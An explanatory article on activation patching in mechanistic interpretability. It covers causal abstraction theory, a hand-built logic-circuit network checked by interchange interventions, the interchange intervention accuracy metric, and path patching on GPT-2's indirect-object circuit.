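# Causal abstraction as a theory of what activation patching measures

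## Activation patching and the question of what it measures

Activation patching is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. A researcher runs a network on one input, replaces some of its internal numbers with those it computed on another input, and records how the output changes. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal description of a system correctly simplifies a detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it in *Causal Abstraction* as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. On their account, patching compares a network with an algorithm that somebody thinks it implements. Researchers agree on what patching does to the network but disagree about what one may conclude from the result.

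### Inside a transformer

These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which the transformer's layers then update one after another.

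Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over only that token and the ones before it, then outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. People usually call the entries between the two matrices "neurons".

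Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, and whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any value the network computes along the way, such as a single neuron's value, a head's output or the residual stream at some layer and position. Unlike the weights, activations change from input to input.

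### One patch, step by step

A competent model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The two computations must differ somewhere between the landmark's name and the output in a way that changes the answer, and a patch tests one candidate site for that difference.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. This input is the *source*.
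2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and note the output. This input is the *base*.
3. Run the base again. When the computation reaches the chosen activation, say the residual stream after layer 20 at the last token of the landmark's name, overwrite it with the stored vector from the source. Let everything after that proceed as usual.
4. Compare the output of the third run with that of the second.

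Lincroft and colleagues show this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with slightly longer prompts ending in "in the city of". They copied the layer-20 vector at "Tower" onto "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", and left the other layer-20 vectors from the Colosseum prompt unchanged. The model's continuation changed from Rome to Paris.

The two prompts are deliberately similar. Both are in English, concern a landmark, and call for a place name, so patching leaves unchanged whatever the model computes identically on both. A patch therefore can't detect a component whose activation is the same on the two prompts, even if the model needs that component for both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a different source prompt, an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. Pairing "in the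 city of" with "in the country of" would locate what determines which attribute the model recalls.

Researchers sweep activation patching over many layers and positions, and some of the results follow from the architecture alone. For example, copying the residual stream at the final position after the last layer must produce the source's output, because the logits there depend on nothing else. A perfect score at that site is therefore uninformative.

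The usual way to put a number on the change is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is −4 on the base, +4 on the source and +2 after the patch. Researchers often rescale it so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the full behaviour of the source:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

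Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of it. Each component therefore contributes a roughly constant number of logit units. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both cities' logits equally.

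The logit difference can be misleading when a patch simply wrecks the computation. If every logit comes out equal, the difference is 0, which scores 0.5 in the example above. Nanda (2023) warns of this case in *How to Think About Activation Patching*. Looking at the separate logits helps, since damage alone is unlikely to raise "Paris" above all other cities. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing the metric, or the way the second input is made, could change the conclusions about which components matter.

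### Two directions and several names

The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts each have their own right answer. Often, though, researchers compare a "clean" prompt that triggers the behaviour of interest with a "corrupted" one that does not. They can then run two experiments. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary; if it was, the behaviour breaks.

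Heimersheim and Nanda use a small circuit to show that restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can give different results. Suppose component C switches on only when A and B are both on. Corrupting A in a clean run switches C off, but restoring A in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still off, so restoring one component at a time misses both inputs. If C instead switches on when either A or B is on, restoring A is enough to switch C on, but corrupting A does nothing because B keeps C on, so corrupting one component at a time misses both inputs. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised network. How well patching in a component flips a decision depends on different quantities from how much damage its removal from the weights does, and neither bounds the other.

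The terminology is inconsistent. "Interchange intervention" names the operation in either direction, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose using it as a synonym for "activation patch". "Causal tracing" sometimes means the restoring direction in general and sometimes a version of it that corrupts the input with random noise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. "Resample ablation" means the breaking direction, while "ablation" more generally means disabling a component, commonly by setting it to zero or to its average. Some papers call the base the "destination" or the "target".

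### Networks and algorithms as causal models

"Causal" has a definite sense in all these names. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Here is one with two lines, which takes a landmark as input:

```
city   = location_of(landmark)
answer = city
```

An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the others alone. If the landmark is the Colosseum and we overwrite the first line with `city = Paris`, the answer is Paris, although the landmark is still the Colosseum. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable would have had on a source input. Here the source input is the Eiffel Tower, so the value is Paris.

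A neural network is a very large causal model. Its activations are the variables, and its weights determine how they affect one another. Patching an activation is an intervention on this model. A proposed algorithm is also a causal model, so one can make corresponding interventions on the two and check whether their outputs agree.

The underlying view of causation comes from the philosophy of science, where interventionists hold that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays the same. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use this view to distinguish patching from probing, in which a researcher trains a classifier to recover a feature from a network's activations. They compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough apparatus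 might do this, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Probing can show that information is present in the activations, but showing that the network's output depends on that information requires an intervention.

Two papers from April 2020 applied activation patching to different questions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from the study of medical treatments. A drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects their health, so researchers want to know how much of the drug's total effect runs through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. In their worked example, a language model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities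 were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set a component to the value it takes on "man", and measured how much the ratio of the two probabilities changed, which is called an indirect effect. Unlike a doctor, who can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, researchers can run the same network under both conditions.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". They began with a short program that solves the task by computing the relation between the two words, storing it in a variable called *lexrel*, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". They then tested whether BERT, a Google language model that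 they had trained further on such examples, had an internal state that served the same function as *lexrel*. Under their interventions, BERT's behaviour matched the program's on large subsets of the examples, but not on all of them.

Vig and colleagues intervened on a network's internal states to measure how much of an effect passes through a component. Geiger, Richardson and Potts also intervened on internal states, but to test the much stronger claim that a particular program correctly describes the network.

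### Three readings of one number

People interpret an activation patching score, such as 0.75, as the size of an effect, as an indication of where some information is located, or as evidence that the network implements an algorithm.

As an effect size, a patching result needs little support, because it reports only what was measured on one pair of prompts, for example that replacing one activation with another raised the logit difference by 6. A claim about the effect in general requires averaging over a population of prompt pairs, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the population of tests an explicit part of the evaluation. The evaluation should also state the replacement value and metric, since *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists both among the choices that alter results and that researchers often leave implicit.

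Most patching studies try to find where a model holds information, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026). Here the claim would be that the model holds the landmark's location at layer 20, on the last token of the name. The score fits that claim, but it also fits a model that holds the same information in several places, or one in which the information is only passing through that site. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example of the latter. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" one position forward and a neuron that responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored value already reflects the head's copying. Lincroft and colleagues note that their own demonstration does not establish that the information sits only at that site, or that the site matters for other prompts. A claim about location needs a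 sweep over sites, preferably in both directions and on several kinds of prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

The algorithmic reading asks for more again. The two-line model above predicts the Llama result correctly. So does this one:

```
name   = landmark
answer = location_of(name)
```

If `name` is given its Eiffel Tower value while the input is the Colosseum, the answer is again Paris. The lookup happens before the patched site in one model and after it in the other, but both give the same answer, so this patch cannot distinguish them. A different base might, such as "The Colosseum opened in the year", patched with the same vector from the Eiffel Tower prompt. There is reason to expect the answer to change to 1889 if the vector holds the identity of the landmark, but not if it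 holds only a city. When Lincroft and colleagues decoded the vector at "Tower" directly into vocabulary, "France" came first and "Paris" third, so it probably carries more than a city, although such a readout does not show what the network uses. Supporting an algorithm therefore requires writing it down, specifying which activations correspond to which of its variables, and checking that the network and the algorithm agree on many pairs of base and source, including pairs on which rival algorithms would disagree.

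These readings are easy to confuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching allows "definitive causal claims", which is fair for the size of an effect on the tested prompts but much too strong for claims about location within the model, let alone about the algorithm it uses.

### Why the weights do not settle it

Activation patching needs a theory even though anyone who has the network can read every weight and compute every activation exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues grant that in this sense we already have all the low-level causal facts, but say that these facts don't help people understand why the model behaves as it does. Millière and Buckner argue similarly that writing a language model out as a single mathematical function would not explain its behaviour in a particular context. They call it a "re-description fallacy" to treat "it only multiplies matrices" as an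 answer to a question about causal organisation.

Weather and economies pose the same problem of too many small variables, but nobody can set those variables at will. Researchers can set a network's variables exactly, so they have enough data. They still need a standard for when a two-line program counts as a correct simplification of billions of multiplications. Matching outputs is not enough, because the two programs above give the same answer for every landmark and differ only in what their middle variable holds.

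Causal abstraction offers a standard that covers the program's intermediate variables. Roughly, the researcher assigns a group of activations to each variable in the program, and the program is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a group and intervening on its variable always have matching effects. Patching experiments test a sample of these interventions, and the researcher can report the share in which the effects match. How much a high share proves depends heavily on how freely the researcher could choose the groups.

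## A hand-built network that implements a small logic circuit exactly

When researchers choose a network's weights by hand, they can check the results of a patching experiment against a known algorithm. They can't do this with a trained network, because nobody knows in advance which algorithm it will learn. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network with only thirteen variables, small enough to check the whole theory with pencil and paper.

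### The circuit and the weights

The circuit takes two pairs of objects and answers one question: are the pairs alike in being same or different? The answer is yes for square–square and circle–circle, where both pairs match. It is also yes for square–circle and circle–triangle, where neither does, and no when only one pair matches. Psychologists use this task to test for abstract thought because it calls for a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not so far. With each object coded as 0 or 1, the circuit is:

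```
B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0
B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0
C  = 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0
```

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the layer before it and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Call the inputs $x$, the hidden layers $h$ and $g$, and the output $y$. Every weight is 1, −1, −0.99 or zero. Written out unit by unit, with the zero weights left out, the network is:

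$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), & h_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\\ h_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), & h_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}g_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4), & g_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\\ g_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2), & g_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4)\end{aligned}$$

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1+g_2-0.99\,g_3-0.99\,g_4)$$

The $h$ layer computes differences. Its first two units subtract the objects of the left pair in opposite orders, so at most one of them is above zero, and their sum is the distance between the two objects in the left pair. Call that sum $p$, and call the corresponding sum for the right pair $q$. The $g$ layer then holds ReLU($p-q$), ReLU($q-p$), $p$ and $q$, which gives

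$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big).$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, $y$ is 0 when the pairs are alike and 0.01 when they are not. So 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

The paper prints the last two weights, on $g_3$ and $g_4$, as +0.99, which must be a slip. With those signs, the input (1,0,1,0) gives 1.98, which means "no", but the circuit answers "yes" because both pairs differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a larger version of the network, and their formula for its output subtracts the corresponding terms.

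If the inputs are only 0 and 1, those two weights could be zero, because $|p-q|$ alone is zero exactly when the pairs are alike. The weights matter in the larger version, which has three kinds of object, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by unequal amounts.

### Assigning neurons to variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard assign the network's neurons to the circuit's variables like this:

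| Circuit variable | Neurons | How to read them |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$, one each | the value itself |
| B1 | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | $h_3$ and $h_4$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | $y$ | 1 if $y \le 0$, otherwise 0 |
| none | $g_1$ to $g_4$ | ignored |

The grouping is a *partition*, meaning that no neuron belongs to two groups. Each reading rule is a *value map*. Together, the value maps form a map $\tau$ from full states of the network to full states of the circuit. For instance, on the input (1,0,0,0), the network computes $h=(1,0,0,0)$, $g=(1,0,1,0)$ and $y=0.01$. $\tau$ maps this state to B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0, which are the values the circuit computes for that input.

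Another map, $\omega$, translates interventions. Fixing $h_1$ and $h_2$ at (1,0) becomes fixing B1 at 0. Fixing $h_1$ alone has no translation, because it settles only part of what determines B1. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a more everyday example. It compares a model of 99 voters who respond to campaign advertisements with a simpler model that keeps only the vote totals of three groups. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes does not correspond to any particular setting of the totals, so the comparison has to leave it out.

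### Two routes to the same state

The circuit is an *exact transformation* of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. Here $L$ is the low-level model (the network), $H$ is the high-level model (the circuit), and Run gives the values of all the variables when the computation has finished. On the left-hand side, one intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the final state. On the right-hand side, one translates the intervention, carries it out on the circuit, and runs the circuit. The two routes have to end in the same place every time. There are also two conditions on $\omega$: it must reach every intervention under consideration on the circuit, and if one intervention contains another, so must their translations.

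An exact transformation can use any $\tau$ and $\omega$ that meet these conditions. A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation in which both maps come from a partition and a set of value maps, as they do here. Each variable in the algorithm then has its own neurons.

An interchange intervention tests the equation in one case. Here the base is (1,1,0,0), in which both pairs match, and the source is (1,0,0,0), in which the left pair does not match.

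1. On the base, every hidden unit is 0 and $y=0$, so the answer is "yes".
2. On the source, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are (1,0).
3. Copying those two values into the base run makes $h=(1,0,0,0)$.
4. The next layer is then $g=(1,0,1,0)$, and $y=1-0.99=0.01$, so the answer is "no".

In the circuit, the same interchange sets B1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 1. They are unequal, so C is 0, which is also "no".

This patch only reproduces the source's answer, which a much cruder mechanism could also do. A better test keeps the source but changes the base to (1,1,0,1), so that the unpatched answer is "no" on both inputs. After the patch, $h=(1,0,0,1)$ and $g=(0,0,1,1)$, so the weighted sum is −1.98, ReLU turns it into 0, and the answer is "yes". The circuit gives the same answer, since B1 and B2 are now both 0. Copying the source's answer would have given "no", so it cannot explain this result.

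For this network a short proof covers all the remaining cases. After any allowed intervention on the inputs or on the $h$ layer, $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1, with $p=0$ exactly when B1 = 1 and $q=0$ exactly when B2 = 1. That leaves four possibilities:

| $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | B1 | B2 | C | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
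| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked their larger version by computer and found that the network and the algorithm agreed in every case. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for a patch on one intermediate variable and 531,441 combinations for a patch on both, each from its own source.

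They also show that any assignment of this kind breaks down into three operations. One drops the neurons that have no counterpart, here the $g$ layer, and connects what came before them directly to what came after. Another merges each group of neurons into a single variable. The last merges values. Here (1,0) and (0,1) both become "different", since which way round the objects differ has no later effect.

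Merging $h_1$ and $h_2$ is harmless here because they have identical outgoing weights in the equations for the $g$ layer, so everything downstream depends only on their sum. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes a case where merging variables went wrong. Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising it increased the disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite results, so "raise total cholesterol" is not a well-defined intervention in a model of heart disease.

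### Values that no input produces

The rule for reading B1 can fail when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are set by hand instead of copied from a source. If we use the base (1,1,0,0) again and set both units to 1, then $g=(2,0,2,0)$ and $y=2-1.98=0.02$, so the network outputs "no". But the two units are equal, so B1 is read as 1, and since B2 is also 1, the circuit outputs "yes".

No input produces this state, because $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ cannot both be positive. We can fix the problem by making the value map partial, meaning undefined for some values. For inputs of 0 and 1, the map needs to cover only (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Setting the units to (1,1) then has no translation, so the definition does not require the network and the circuit to agree about it.

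No reading rule works for all positive values, though reading B1 as "both units are zero" does give the right answer at (1,1). With $h_2$ and $h_4$ held at zero, the network outputs "yes" when ($h_1$, $h_3$) is (1, 1), (0.1, 1) or (0.1, 0.001), and "yes" has to mean that B1 and B2 are equal. Together, these three cases imply that B1 at $h_1=1$ equals B2 at $h_3=0.001$. But the network outputs "no" for (1, 0.001), so they must differ. With the output read as above, the circuit therefore abstracts this network only if the value maps are partial.

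The set of allowed interventions is therefore part of the claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that if the value maps cover every value the inputs produce, every interchange intervention has a translation. This is a good reason to patch in values from real runs rather than arbitrary numbers. It also means that a perfect match implies nothing about what the network will do when someone sets a unit to zero or adds a large vector to a layer, unless some input produces the resulting values.

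In larger networks, researchers rarely write the value maps for intermediate variables by hand. They can instead run the network and the algorithm on the same input and pair each group's activations with the value of its variable. Sometimes this alone can rule out an assignment. Suppose we assigned B1 to $h_3$ and $h_4$. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) both leave those units at (0,0), but B1 is 1 for one input and 0 for the other, so no consistent value map exists.

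### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks seldom satisfy the equation in every case, so researchers report how often it holds. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), which Geiger and coauthors proposed in 2022, is the share of interchange interventions after which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)))=\mathrm{out}(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big]$$

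The bracket is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and the researcher draws the interventions from the distribution $P$. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

In the hand-built network, the choice of $P$ affects whether a patch gives the circuit's answer. Suppose $P$ assigns B1 to $g_3$ and B2 to $g_4$. A probe could read B1 from $g_3$ without error, because $g_3$ equals $p$, which is 0 when the left pair matches and 1 when it does not. But copying $g_3$ from the source (1,0,0,0) into the base (1,1,0,0) gives $g=(0,0,1,0)$ and $y=0$, which is "yes" where the circuit's answer is "no". The network uses $g_1$ and $g_2$ to compare the pairs, and the patch does not change either of them.

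Over all 256 pairs of base and source, patching B1 under this wrong assignment gives an IIA of 62.5%. Half of the pairs have the same B1 in base and source, so the patch changes nothing and the network automatically agrees with the circuit. On the 128 pairs where B1 differs, the IIA is 25%. In the 32 cases that agree, the base has a matching left pair and a non-matching right pair, and the source has a non-matching left pair. A researcher who tested only those cases would report 100%, and the score couldn't be attributed to patches that had no effect, because each one changes the output from "no" to "yes", exactly as in the circuit.

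An IIA of 100% means that, for a given algorithm, assignment and set of interventions, the two outputs agreed in every case tested. If the researcher tested every intervention that $\omega$ translates, no output disagreements remain. A sample can miss some. If 1,000 random draws produce no failures, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%, but only for the population sampled. IIA also compares only outputs, while an exact transformation requires all the algorithm's variables to agree. If one intermediate variable feeds another, IIA could miss a wrong intermediate value.

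A perfect IIA also doesn't show how a network will behave on new inputs. If the two −0.99 weights are set to zero, the network still passes every test on inputs of 0 and 1, with an IIA of 100%. But when a third object, coded as 2, is added, only the original network stays correct. For the input (0,2,0,1), both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes". The original network computes $1-2.97$, which ReLU turns into 0, meaning "yes", while the altered network outputs 1, meaning "no". Even the original network fails on some inputs, such as (1,0,0.001,0), where both pairs differ but it answers "no". Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point about a child who solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, and a failure would show that the original test had missed the relevant skill.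 A perfect score also doesn't rule out other algorithms or assignments that fit equally well.

IIA is one version of a broader notion, *approximate abstraction*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it by three choices: a measure of how close two high-level states are, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results. IIA uses "same output or not" as the measure and the average as the statistic. The earlier *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) started from the worst case. Its basic definition of an abstraction's error is the largest distance between the two routes over all allowed interventions and background conditions, which is zero exactly when the abstraction is exact. A single wrong answer among the 531,441 double patches above would leave the IIA over 99.999% but make the worst-case error as large as possible.

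The worst case isn't always the right standard. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Nobody turning up a thermostat has this in mind, so a good model of room temperature need not cover it. They therefore also define a version that weights each low-level way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. In interpretability, the choice between the worst case and the average depends on the explanation's purpose. An average suits a description of typical behaviour, but it can hide a rare failure that a safety argument has to exclude.

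If a network departs from the circuit on one input, one can always write a second circuit that includes the exception and fits perfectly. On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, the network strictly implements this second circuit. They suggest that the simpler circuit may still explain more, for example if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. The simpler circuit would also let us describe the network as *mis*representing that input. IIA measures only fit, so it can't be used to decide which description is better.

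### How the definitions developed

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trace the idea of grouping small variables into large ones back at least to work by Iwasaki and Simon in 1994. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first definition of exact transformation, for probabilistic models. It requires the two models to imply the same distribution over high-level variables after each allowed intervention.

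Beckers and Halpern showed that this was too permissive. In their simplest counterexample, the only intervention allowed is to do nothing, and each model has one background condition with probability 1. Two unrelated models then count as exact transformations of each other, because each has only one outcome to match. In another counterexample, the variable X2 copies X1 in the first model and does not depend on it in the second. The two models still count as exact transformations if the first permits only interventions on X1, the second permits only interventions that set both variables to the same value, and $\omega$ pairs these interventions up.

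They responded with a series of stricter definitions. They derived $\omega$ from $\tau$ instead of choosing it freely, and they required every high-level state to have a low-level counterpart. *Strong* abstraction also requires a low-level counterpart for every possible intervention on the high-level model. Constructive abstraction, the strictest, adds the partition into groups, and they expected it to be the most useful in practice. They conjectured that under minor conditions strong abstractions are always constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), by Englberger and Dhami, describes strong abstractions that are not constructive.

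*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied constructive abstraction to neural networks, a year after the BERT experiments with *lexrel*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues changed the theory in two ways between their first version in 2023 and the journal version in 2025. They allowed partial value maps, where Beckers and Halpern had required maps to cover every possible value, and they allowed interventions that modify a variable's rule instead of replacing it with a constant. Trained networks require this because they often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables, and a researcher may have to rotate a layer's coordinates before any grouping works. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation as constructive abstraction after such a re-description, and leave open which re-descriptions to allow.

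Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate all of these notions in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. They say there is still no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. In their framework, a model answers a set of queries, such as "what is the output if this variable is set by hand?", and an abstraction is a consistent translation between the queries of two models. The framework also covers quantum circuits.

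Lorenz and Tull's main addition for interpretability is a stricter notion, *mechanism-level* abstraction. Constructive abstraction only requires the results of interventions to match. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each rule in the algorithm to correspond to a specific part of the network that does the same job. The hand-built network at least has a suitable structure, with two units for each of the lower gates and the remaining layers for the top one. They leave to future work how often ordinary examples of causal abstraction meet the stricter condition.

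## Name completion in GPT-2: patching components and paths

In a trained model, researchers have to find both the algorithm and the activations that carry it out. Wang, Variengien and colleagues attempted this for name completion in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues still treat the result as the nearest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026). Other researchers have reused the task to study patches on single directions in activation space and to fit algorithms to untrained models.

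### The task and the heads

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

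For the second input, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repetition, so the sentence no longer has a single right completion.

They ascribed this algorithm to the model:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

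GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The proposed circuit contains 26 of them, grouped into seven classes. "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Note at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and note its position |
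| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same information, using the note at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry it to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to supply the answer when the name movers are disabled |

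The evidence for the name movers' role is good. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through each head's weights as if it had the head's full attention, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers ran fewer checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and they list several that they skipped for lack of time.

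Their experiment on the S-inhibition heads changed the picture of step 2. "Avoid John" could mean avoiding a word or avoiding a place in the sentence. They patched these heads from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both, and found that the logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than identity, and the model mostly passes along which position to ignore.

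The circuit also suggests that repeating both names could fool the model. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, though they admit that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. The algorithm doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name about 77% of the time when both names occurred twice, because step 2 would remove both and leave step 3 with nothing to output.

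### Patching one path at a time

Patching a head's whole output shows how much changes as a result, but not which later parts of the network use that output. To find out, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which sends the changed value only along chosen connections.

Suppose we want to know whether head 8.6 influences where head 9.9 attends. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with *key* vectors at the positions it can attend to, then sums *value* vectors using those weights. We therefore ask whether 8.6 affects the query of 9.9.

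1. Run the original prompt and the three-name prompt, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with 8.6 set to its value from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only that query, and let everything after it respond.
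5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits through a direct path, and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and finally for heads that affect the values of that second group.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their running example is a network with a residual stream and two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$:

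$$G(x)=f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big)+f_0(x)+x.$$

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each route to the output. Numbering the copies gives

$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0,$$

and a path patch gives some copies the second input while the rest keep the first. For example, let $f_0(x)=2x$ and $f_1(z)=z^2$, with 1 as the first input and 0 as the second. The unpatched output is $9+2+1=12$. Patching the whole of $f_0$ changes both $x_1$ and $x_3$ and gives 2, a drop of 10. Changing $x_3$ alone, the route through $f_1$, gives 4, and changing $x_1$ alone gives 10. So 8 of the 10 units pass through $f_1$ and 2 go straight to the output.

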